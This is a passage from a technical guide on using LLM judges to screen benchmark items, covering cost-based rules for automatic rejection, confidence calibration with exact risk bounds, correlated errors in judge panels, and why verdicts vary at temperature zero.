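A team using several judges must also decide whether to require agreement on a flag or on a pass. Requiring agreement on a pass, as ClaimDB does, passes fewer items than requiring agreement on a flag. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three judges marked 1,000 proofs. Passing a proof only when all three agreed, instead of any two, raised the share of passed proofs that deserved to pass by 11 percentage points, but lowered the share of deserving proofs that passed by 13.5.

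### Choosing hard criteria by their costs

Whether a criterion should be hard depends on how often its flags are right and on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the precision of its flags, *L* the cost of losing a sound item and *R* the cost of a review. Rejecting a flagged item automatically costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, because the team loses something only when the flag is false. Routing the item costs *R*, if reviewers always decide correctly. Automatic rejection is therefore cheaper when

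*p* > 1 − *R*/*L*.

If a review costs $5 and a replacement item costs $20, the flags must be right more than 75 percent of the time. If the 100 hard flaws divide evenly among the four hard criteria, each criterion has 25 violations, and the judge in the example catches 20 of them. It also wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 975 items, or about 29, so only 41 percent of its flags on that criterion are right. To reach 75 percent, the judge would need a false-flag rate of about 0.7 percent, or the flaw would have to affect about 10 percent of the candidates.

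The cost of losing a good item varies far more than the cost of a review. A question that a model writes for a few cents costs less to replace than to review, so rejecting it when flagged is cheaper at any precision. KINA's questions cost $111 each, so with a $5 review, rejecting flagged questions without review is cheaper only if the flags are right more than 95 percent of the time.

This is a version of Chow's rule, which comes from 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a form in which a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *c*. The classifier should then decide only when one answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. Setting *c* to *R*/*L* gives the threshold above. (In that literature, "rejection" means declining to decide, which corresponds to routing here.) The survey *Machine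 Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimates, as they always are for a language model. A team should therefore want a comfortable margin over the threshold before it makes a criterion hard.

Reviewers also miss flaws. If they overlook a share *m* of the real ones, and admitting one costs *A*, then routing costs *R* + *pmA*, and the threshold becomes

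*p* > (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *mA*).

### Safety, privacy and clarity

Under this second formula, a hard rule can make sense for safety and privacy even when many of its flags are false. Suppose that publishing someone's medical details does $1,000 of harm and that reviewers overlook 5 percent of such cases. With the other costs unchanged, the threshold falls from 75 percent to 15/70, or 21 percent, and the example's 41 percent is above it. The safety flags in the ShellBench check are also above it, since people confirmed 10 out of 17, or 59 percent.

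A flaw's severity matters here only because reviewers make mistakes. If *m* were zero, *A* would drop out of the formula, and even a very harmful item could safely go to a reviewer. There are also other reasons to keep such items from reviewers: reading abusive material is unpleasant, and each extra reader of private data is a further breach.

A hard rule doesn't help with violations the judge misses. In the example, 17 of the 680 accepted items have a hard flaw. If each did $1,000 of harm, the expected damage would be about $25 per accepted item, five times the cost of reviewing it. A team worried enough about privacy to reject on a single flag should probably also have people read what the judge accepts, as Yang and colleagues did.

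Privacy is the weaker of the two cases, because redaction can save many of the items and judges may be less dependable on privacy than on other subjects. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared models' labels for responses with people's, and the privacy category had the most disagreements in English.

Clarity seldom justifies a hard rule, because a reviewer can usually repair an unclear item. Suppose an item costs $20, a review $5 and a repair $3. Rejecting the item wastes $20 if the flag is false and $17, net of the repair, if it is true, so routing it to a reviewer is cheaper even if every flag is right. This changes only when an item costs little more than a review and a repair. Cookie-Bench's logical completeness would also be better as a soft criterion, since an editor can often remove a contradictory requirement or supply a missing reference.

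### The case for automatic rejection

The main argument for rejecting items before a person sees them is that there are often many candidates and few experts. For *UQ*, Nie and colleagues needed only 500 questions. At three minutes each, a person would have needed more than 1,300 hours to read the questions that their model judges removed. The screen was strict, since a question had to pass every yes-or-no criterion in each of three separate calls. Even if it discarded thousands of good questions, reviewers still had about 15 times as many as they needed.

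In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) defend strict filtering as a principle. They built a benchmark for systems that search company reports, laws and patents, and their judge, GPT-5 Nano, discarded any question that failed any of five criteria. Researchers then checked 120 discarded questions and 120 accepted ones, and found that 59 of the discarded questions were sound, almost exactly the proportion in the worked example. Cho and Lee consider this acceptable because missing questions, unlike flawed ones, don't damage the evaluation.

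The argument is persuasive for the paper's own benchmark, where a model wrote several versions of each question from the same facts, so losing one version mattered very little. But the screen also let through more flaws than one would expect from its reported recall of 84 percent. Of the questions that passed, 12 in 120 were flawed, and the recall figure depends on the sample's even split between passes and fails. If the judge had passed four-fifths of the full pool, the same flaw rates among passes and fails would give a recall of about 56 percent.

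### The case against it

Strict judges can discard a large share of good items. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on questions about drug labels, compared its judge's verdicts on 49 question-and-answer pairs with those of human annotators. The annotators accepted 41 pairs, but the judge failed 17 of those, so only 7 of its 24 flags were correct. A smaller check in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used 30 items, half accepted and half rejected, and found that people agreed with GPT-5 on 21 of them. That paper accepts the loss of valid items in exchange for a cleaner test set.

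A more serious objection is the bias towards easier items that *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* found. The study's main filter had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate each sentence and flag any pair where the supposedly acceptable sentence didn't score higher. The filter removed 426 pairs from the Quebec French set. Native speakers had failed to support the benchmark's label in only 85 of these, so the other 341 were sound by that standard. In one of the 341, 92 percent of the native speakers preferred the intended word, *matériaux*, to *médiums*, but every model-based filter in the study flagged the pair.

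Across the English and French sets, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on the valid pairs that the filter flagged than on those it accepted. Removing all flagged pairs raised their scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In a repeat on Dutch sentences, with the filter and analysis fixed beforehand, the gap was 13.4 points and the rise was 1.6.

People also tend to flag pairs that models find difficult. Sound pairs flagged by a single human judge were 13.7 points harder than the rest, so part of the effect comes from screening of any kind. Screening hardly changed the models' rankings, but it inflated their absolute scores, which made the models look closer to mastery than they were. The study recommends sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them.

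*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) followed a similar policy with questions about facts. Its check selected 237 facts because four strong models all failed at least one question about each. Reviewers found only 43 were low quality. Deleting all 237 automatically would have removed the other 194, which were among the most useful for showing what models don't know.

The evidence about unusual phrasing is less direct. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters, some of them language models, on web text of the kind used for training. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts classified as African American Language than those classified as White Mainstream English. But the classifier was unreliable. In another collection, annotators found features of African American Language in less than a third of the texts it had labelled that way with at least 80 percent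 confidence, and many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. So some of what the filters removed may have been junk. A team that collects questions from the public should still check whether its judge flags dialect more often.

An item's language can also affect the model's verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labelled 71 percent of the French queries in one category as safe but only 30 percent of the Hindi ones. A rule that kept only queries labelled safe would reject 29 percent of the French queries and 70 percent of the Hindi ones. These figures don't show which labels were right. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), presenting the same comparisons in Chinese or in a mixture of Chinese and English reversed 11 to 14 percent of judges' preferences. The judges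 were most accurate in English but didn't systematically favour English text.

Collecting more candidates makes up for the number of sound items lost, but it doesn't restore the kinds that the judge tends to flag, because the replacements go through the same screen. Routing is therefore the better default for any criterion on which the judge may wrongly flag difficult or unusual items. If there are too many flags to review, the team can first reduce the pool at random, which loses some sound items but doesn't make the benchmark easier.

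## Measuring confidence and deciding which verdicts go to a human

A rule based on flags alone doesn't account for the judge's confidence in each verdict. If the judge puts the chance that one question is unambiguous at 51 percent and the chance for another at 99 percent, both pass. The rule also rejects a candidate that fails a hard criterion, even if the verdict was close. With a measure of the judge's confidence, a team can send doubtful verdicts to reviewers and automate the rest. This works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

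### Signals of doubt

| Signal | How to obtain it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the judge gave to "pass" or "fail" when it wrote the verdict | Some providers don't return it |
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge for a number | The number may have little to do with whether the verdict is right |
| Repeated sampling | Run the same prompt several times with some randomness and count how often the verdict recurs | It costs more calls and misses any mistake the judge makes every time |
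| Simulated annotators | Run the prompt several times with different examples of human verdicts and average the results | It needs human examples as well as more calls |
| Disagreement between models | Ask several models for a verdict | Different models make many of the same mistakes |

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposes measuring a judge's confidence with simulated annotators. In the main version, the judge answers five times, each time after reading five past choices by a different human annotator. The final verdict is the one with the highest average probability across the five answers, and that average is the confidence. It is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

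A confidence signal can be too high or too low, or it can fail to rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. Expected calibration error measures the first problem. It groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. AUROC measures the second problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

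When GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, picked the better of two chatbot replies, its token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.217. Simulated annotators cut this to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. Most of the improvement in calibration came from averaging over five varied prompts rather than from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with coin flips, the calibration error still fell to 0.113, about 85 percent of the full reduction.

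A newer comparison is less favourable to simulated annotators. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested several signals on open models that chose between two answers, and tried simulated annotators with two of the models on three benchmarks. In all six cases, simulated annotators had a lower calibration error than token probability but also a lower AUROC (0.59 to 0.69, against 0.66 to 0.74).

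Stated confidence did worst, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 for all four models on every benchmark. Its calibration error could still be low. For Llama 3.1 70B on one benchmark, it was 0.096, about half the error for token probability. This can happen because a judge that reports 75 percent confidence every time and is right 75 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong.

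When deciding which verdicts go to a human, the ranking of the confidence scores matters more than their absolute values. A team can correct for inflated scores by choosing its threshold from labelled data, but no threshold can separate mistakes from correct verdicts if the mistakes score just as high.

The best confidence signal in *SCOPE* came from asking the model about each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and averaging the two probabilities. Its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. A candidate item has no second answer to swap, so a team could instead ask the model once whether the item meets a criterion and once whether it violates it, though this version still needs testing.

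### Choosing the threshold

*Trust or Escalate* uses human labels to set the confidence threshold for trusting a verdict, rather than taking the model's confidence at face value. When GPT-4-turbo judged pairs of summaries with a target of 90 percent accuracy, trusting every verdict with at least 90 percent confidence met the target in only 42 percent of trial runs.

Let *f*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on an input *x* and *c*(*x*) its confidence, between 0 and 1. The *selective evaluator* returns *f*(*x*) when *c*(*x*) is at least a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. People label a calibration set. Let *n* be the number of calibration items with confidence of at least λ, and *k* the number of those on which the judge disagrees with the human label. The *empirical risk* is *k*/*n*.

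A low empirical risk may be luck, so the method uses an upper bound on the true risk:

*R*⁺(λ) = the largest *R* for which P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ.

Here Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements in *n* items if each has a chance *R* of producing one, and δ is the chance of error the team will tolerate. The bound is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation.

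Suppose a team wants at most 10 percent disagreement (α = 0.10) and sets δ to 0.10. At some threshold, the judge disagrees with people on 5 of the 100 calibration items. If the true rate were 9.1 percent, a sample of 100 would contain 5 or fewer disagreements 10 percent of the time, so the bound is 9.1 percent and the threshold passes. A sixth disagreement would raise the bound to 10.3 percent, and lowering δ to 0.05 with 5 disagreements would raise it to 10.2 percent, so either change would make the threshold fail.

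The team tests thresholds from the strictest down, and keeps the last one before the first failure. These figures are invented:

| Threshold | Items at or above it | Disagreements | Empirical risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% |
| 0.90 | 70 | 2 | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.85 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.80 | 130 | 10 | 7.7% | 11.6% |

The team stops at a confidence threshold of 0.80 and uses 0.85. If the calibration set has 200 items, the judge decides half of them and people decide the rest. A team that looked only at the empirical risk would also have accepted 0.80, because its risk of 7.7 percent is below the target.

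Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that one passes by luck. Testing them in a fixed order, called fixed-sequence testing, prevents this. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true risk exceeds α only if it first passes the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most δ. The team must fix its list of thresholds before looking at the labels. The list should also start at a threshold with enough items, because even 20 items with no disagreements give an upper bound of 10.9 percent on the risk.

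The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

P(*f*(*x*) matches the human label, given *c*(*x*) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

for new inputs drawn from the same source.

### What the guarantee delivered

Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries with 500 calibration items, δ of 0.10 and a target of 90 percent agreement with people. A cheap model judged each pair first, and a stronger model judged it only if the cheap one abstained. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target in 90.8 percent of runs and decided 55.7 percent of the pairs on average. GPT-4-turbo, with a threshold chosen by empirical risk alone, decided 57.7 percent of the pairs but met the target in only 47.5 percent of runs.

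The judges also abstained somewhat more often on pairs that people disagreed about. In a separate test on chatbot replies, people agreed with one another 90 percent of the time on pairs the judges decided and 82 percent of the time on pairs where the judges abstained.

The models in that experiment are now old. A more recent paper, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), uses a learned confidence estimator with the same arrangement of judges. On four datasets, the estimator met the target more often than simulated annotators or token probability did.

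*SCOPE* decides more cases than *Trust or Escalate* because its guarantee is weaker. Its error target holds on average over possible calibration sets, whereas the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds for at least a share 1 − δ of them. With 100 accepted calibration items and a 10 percent target, *SCOPE* allows 9 errors, while the exact bound in *Trust or Escalate* allows 5. *SCOPE*'s average error rates in testing were 9.7 to 9.9 percent, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10 percent. A team building a benchmark has only one calibration set, which is a reason to prefer the stricter bound.

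The closest work to item screening, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, August 2026), applies the exact bound to verdicts on whether a single answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's confidence is below a threshold, it searches the web and judges again, and a second threshold applies to the new verdict. On one set of questions with a 20 percent error target, Qwen3-8B decided 7 percent of cases without the search and 82 percent with it. A screen could similarly search the web when an answer key is doubtful.

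Strict targets were much harder to meet. With a 5 percent error target, none of the four judges decided more than 21 percent of any dataset, and they decided almost nothing on the two hardest. The judges were small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones would presumably do better. The guarantee also has a gap, because the proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the program searches many pairs for the one that decides the most cases. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a more conservative version that corrects for the search.

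### Separate thresholds for passes and fails

The calculation needs only human labels that show whether each verdict was right, so a team can apply it to pass and fail verdicts on a criterion, not just to choices between two answers. Two other conditions need more care.

First, the calibration items must resemble the candidates. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), another paper on such guarantees, cautions that they hold only under their stated assumptions and don't certify that a judgment is correct. Jung and colleagues tested a mild mismatch, calibrating on replies from some chatbots and evaluating on replies from others, and still met the target in more than 90 percent of runs. Moving from school arithmetic to graduate chemistry would be a much bigger change. The safest calibration set is a random draw from the candidate pool, and a team should calibrate again when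 candidates come from a new source. Deliberately flawed items help check what a judge can catch, but they should be left out of this set because they change the base rate.

Second, an overall agreement target can be worthless because most candidates have no flaw. Suppose a judge passes every candidate with high confidence, and 5 of 100 calibration items are flawed. The judge disagrees with people on those 5 items, so the upper bound on its disagreement rate is 9.1 percent, as before, and the procedure approves it even though it missed every flaw.

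The remedy is to calibrate passes and fails separately. For passes, the team measures the share of confidently passed items that are flawed. The target for this share has to be well below the base rate, or passing everything would meet it. If 5 percent of candidates are flawed and the team wants at most 1 percent among those it accepts, then with δ at 0.10 it needs 230 confident passes with no flawed items. If one is flawed, it needs 388 in total.

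When confident fails are rejected automatically, the cost rule for hard criteria limits what share of them can be sound items. If a review costs $5 and a replacement costs $20, the limit is 25 percent. If the calibration set has 20 confident fails, no more than 2 of them can be sound. When no confidence threshold meets the limit, every flag on that criterion should go to a reviewer.

Because each target concerns one kind of verdict, the team can run the judge on the whole pool first, then label separate random samples of passes and fails. This takes much less labelling than drawing a single random sample from the whole pool. In the earlier example, the judge flagged about 49 of 1,000 candidates on each hard criterion, so a random sample of 300 would include only about 15 flags per criterion.

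Acceptance needs a single threshold for the whole item, because small error rates add up. If each of seven criteria lets through 1 percent of flawed items, up to 7 percent of the accepted items could have a flaw. The team can instead take the lowest confidence among an item's seven passes as the confidence for the item and have people label the item as sound or flawed overall. The screening rule then becomes:

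1. Reject a candidate if the judge fails it on a hard criterion with confidence at or above that criterion's threshold for fails.
2. Accept it if the judge passes it on every criterion and the lowest confidence is at or above the threshold for acceptance.
3. Otherwise, route it to a reviewer.

With four hard criteria, this rule has five thresholds. If each has a 10 percent chance of missing its target, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50 percent. Setting δ to 0.02 for each keeps that chance within 10 percent but raises the number of flawless passes needed for acceptance from 230 to 390.

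The benefit depends on how well the signal separates mistaken verdicts from correct ones. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 680 candidates, 33 of them flawed. Suppose reviewers also read the 136 candidates that the judge accepted with the least confidence and find 17 of the flawed items, which is plausible for a signal with an AUROC of about 0.7. That leaves 544 automatic acceptances, 16 of them flawed, which lowers the share of flawed items from 5 percent to 3 percent. Reviewers find one flawed item for every 8 they read, compared with one in 21 if they read accepted items at random.

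### Stated confidence on benchmark items

Balepur and colleagues tested confidence on this task by having their judges give a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each verdict on a writing rule. The table shows kappa for five of the 15 open models they tested, with the share of verdicts in brackets.

| Judge | All verdicts | Confidence 9 or 10 | Confidence 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 0.38 | 0.49 (63%) | 0.67 (31%) |
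| Qwen3 32B | 0.35 | 0.43 (63%) | 0.60 (29%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.30 (56%) | 0.26 (47%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.31 | 0.15 (75%) | 0.13 (41%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.02 | 0.02 (99%) | 0.02 (99%) |

Command R agreed with people much more when it gave its top confidence score, so stated confidence isn't always as useless as it was in *SCOPE*. But Qwen3 4B agreed with people less when it was more confident, and Gemma gave nearly every verdict a confidence of 10.

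Even Command R's result may be less helpful than it looks, because it pools 19 rules, and the model applied some far better than others. If its 10s fell mostly on the easy rules, kappa would rise even if the score didn't help identify wrong verdicts on a hard rule. A team should therefore check whether confidence predicts errors within each criterion.

Telling the model to pass borderline cases also puts doubtful items among the passes, where a rule based on flags will miss them. Balepur and colleagues suggest using a stronger model when Command R's confidence is below 9, which would apply to 37 percent of its verdicts.

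### How many votes a panel is worth

Disagreement between models is attractive as a signal because it needs neither token probabilities nor a number from the judge. Its weakness, as with a second judge for hard flags, is that models share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures the loss with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the paper's nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be worth less than 2.6.

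The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A label counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and their label was right for 90.9 percent of those. When any judge disagreed, the majority's label was right only 63.1 percent of the time.

Several plausible remedies failed. Keeping one judge from each of the seven model families left 1.93 effective votes, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456. The whole panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member, and on three other datasets the best member beat the panel.

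*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, did better with a panel of seven models, each given three prompts. The models judged whether a product description supported, contradicted or left open a stated fact about the product, such as its colour. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts given to the same model and at 0.34 between models from different families. Together, the 21 combinations of model and prompt carried about as much information as 2.6 independent votes.

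Even so, this panel was about three percentage points more accurate than its best single judge. With only three judges, varying the model worked better than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9 percent of the time. These accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the panel had already agreed with the reference labels for most products.

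A human audit gives better evidence about unanimity. An expert checked 400 cases in which the panel's majority matched the label assigned when the description was generated. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous cases and 12 of the other 300. Zero in 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent. Because the audit covered only cases where the majority matched the original label, it doesn't show how reliable a unanimous panel is by itself.

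### Accepting on a unanimous pass

The two studies probably differ so much on unanimity because they used different tasks. Whether a description mentions a silver finish is mostly a matter of fact, while people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* deliberately included many contested items. A privacy criterion that forbids phone numbers resembles the first task, and a criterion that requires the wording to allow only one answer is closer to the second. A unanimous pass therefore deserves more trust on the privacy criterion than on the wording criterion.

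The next table estimates what happens if a team accepts an item on a criterion only when every judge passes it. It assumes, as in the earlier example, that each judge misses 20 percent of flaws and wrongly flags 3 percent of sound items. The correlated columns use a correlation of 0.39 and, for three or more judges, the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered errors.

| Judges | Flaws all of them miss, independent errors | Flaws all of them miss, correlated errors | Sound items with a false flag, correlated errors |
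|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7% | 6% |
| 9 | below 0.001% | 2% | 10% |

If 10 percent of candidates fail the criterion, about 0.8 percent of the items that three judges accept would be flawed, eight times the share expected if the judges' errors were independent. The correlation comes from a different task, so these figures indicate the likely scale of the problem but can't replace a measurement on the team's own items.

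A second judge halves the number of missed flaws, which may well justify its cost, but each further judge helps less. The team should choose the second judge from a different model family and send disagreements to a reviewer. Discarding every item the judges disagree on, as ClaimDB's panel did, would lose sound items for little gain. Unanimous agreement is also a confidence signal, and it needs calibration like the others. Before accepting items on the basis of unanimous passes, the team should have people label a random sample of those items and apply the exact bound to the number of flaws they find.

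## Making verdicts repeatable

The judge often behaves differently from one day to the next, even if nobody has changed the prompt, so thresholds a team calibrates on Monday may not suit the pool it screens on Friday. Some of the variation is deliberate randomness, which a setting can reduce. The rest comes from the computers that run the model and from updates to the model.

### What temperature changes

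A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. *Temperature* sets how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities, and at 0, the model always takes the most likely token.

Suppose a judge writes only "pass" or "fail" and has a 70 percent chance of passing an item at temperature 1. At temperature *T*, that chance becomes 0.7^(1/*T*) / (0.7^(1/*T*) + 0.3^(1/*T*)).

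| Temperature | Chance of a pass | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature to 0 makes runs agree because the judge always gives its most likely verdict. Suppose it calls an item sound in 70 percent of runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it calls the item sound every time, which raises the chance of a correct verdict from 70 to 100 percent if the item is sound but lowers it from 30 percent to zero if the item is flawed.

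The verdict is harder to predict when the judge writes a reason first. At temperature zero, the judge picks the most likely token at every step, which produces one particular reason. That reason may lead to a fail even if 70 percent of the reasons the judge could have written lead to a pass.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a judge at three temperatures. The judge scored each version of replies that a model had rewritten in steps to be more or less flattering to the user. Variation between repeated scores for the same reply grew about tenfold across the temperatures, but the average scores followed the intended order equally well, with a correlation of about 0.88. A screen that scores each item only once can't average out this variation.

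### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model performs many such sums, and on a shared server their order depends on how busy the server is. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its programs may split up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The same candidate can therefore get slightly different probabilities at different times.

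In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changes in batch size as the main reason why model services' outputs vary at temperature zero. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result every time, but changing the batch size changed the result. The identical results were evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

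The lab then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same every time, but at the next token, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

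This fix makes responses slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it and slows the server roughly in proportion to their number. A team that runs an open-weight judge on its own machines can use either method, but customers of a hosted model can't install them.

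Setting a random seed, where a provider allows it, doesn't remove this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws, while the numerical differences arise before any draw.

Rounding matters most for close verdicts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge that writes a reason first makes many word choices, any of which may be close, and one different word early on can lead to a different verdict.

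Running a model locally often makes its verdicts more repeatable. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of medical AI agents, measured how much decisions vary for reasons unrelated to the patient. At temperature zero, this variation disappeared for three of four local models, but it was 0.027 for the fourth and 0.023 for a hosted model.

The provider may also change the model, and no temperature setting protects against this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) warns that hosted models can change without notice and describes its results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026.

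### How often verdicts change

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose the better of two replies for 29 tasks. Each model made every choice 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature zero. At temperature zero, the flip rate (the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict) fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of the 29 tasks, and on one of them half of its runs differed from the most common verdict.

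Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but they could also come from a bias towards whichever reply came first, since the order of the two replies varied at random between runs. The replies were also close in quality, which makes flips more likely. These rates therefore probably overestimate the flips in a screen, where the judge is given exactly the same text each time and many candidates have no obvious flaw.

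*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) kept the order fixed. Four judges on one Google cloud platform compared each reply from ten models with a fixed baseline reply ten times, at temperature zero and with the model version held constant. Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the chance that two runs disagree, which gives higher figures than Yagubyan's definition. If one run in ten differs from the rest, the flip rate is 20 percent by Ayyagari's definition and 10 percent by Yagubyan's.

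On the 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the rate was 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On other comparisons, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly 10 percent. A team can't assume that a pinned judge is stable, or that a more expensive judge is more stable.

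Gemini's verdict changed across ten runs on only about 12 percent of comparisons. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. The 12 percent figure comes from dividing the overall disagreement rate, 4.9 percent, by that 40 percent. Because the flips are concentrated in so few comparisons, a few re-runs can reveal most of the unstable items in a screen.

Ayyagari didn't disable caching, in which a service stores a response and returns it again for an identical request. A cached verdict looks perfectly stable, so the true rates may be higher. Anyone who measures a judge's flip rate should turn caching of responses off. (The discount for repeated prompt text is a different feature and doesn't store verdicts.)

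### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges at temperature zero with caching disabled, and repeated the judgments three to five times for 16 of them. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means the judge always agrees with itself. But it chose the reply in one position about 69 percent of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. On questions with objectively correct answers, its kappa was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose the reply in one position about 62 percent of the time.

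A screening judge doesn't choose between two replies, but it can be consistent in an equally useless way by passing every candidate, which gives it a flip rate of zero.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove such biases. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, presented pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the judge failed to reverse its verdict when the order was swapped. They tested two Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. When the two answers were similar in quality, the smaller model's failure rate stayed at about 38 percent across that range. Swapping the answers changes the input, and the judge responded to that change at every temperature.

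In a screen, the corresponding risk is a change in the prompt's wording. Yagubyan tested a second prompt that asked for the same judgment in different words, and the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Tidying up the prompt halfway through the pool probably causes more variation than leaving the temperature unfixed.

### From one criterion to seven

Small flip rates add up over several criteria, just as false flags do. If two runs disagree on each criterion with probability *f*, and the changes are independent, at least one of seven verdicts will change with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^7. At Haiku's flip rate of 0.13 percent, 0.9 percent of candidates would have at least one changed verdict. That share rises to 7 percent at a flip rate of 1 percent, and to 30 percent at Gemini's rate of 4.9 percent.

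The changes probably cluster on borderline candidates, which would make the totals lower. The rates come from comparisons of chatbot replies, so a team needs to measure its own.

A flip rate of 1 percent could mean that about 680 of 10,000 candidates get at least one different verdict on a second run. For a sound candidate with no flags, one change is enough to turn acceptance into review or rejection. The benchmark might stay about the same size, because some items enter as others leave, so a team that compares only the totals would miss these changes.

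Repeated runs also tempt people to keep whichever result they prefer. If someone reruns the judge on a contributor's failed item until it passes, the flag becomes meaningless. The team should decide beforehand how many runs count and how to combine them.

### Judges without a temperature setting

Many of the strongest models of late 2026 no longer let users choose a temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting for both models, and Claude Opus 5 has the same restriction. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. TanStack, which makes software for connecting programs to these models, also lists Sonnet 5 and the other fifth-generation models as rejecting the setting. The older Sonnet 4.6 accepted it, and Ayyagari's 2026 experiments ran that model at temperature zero.

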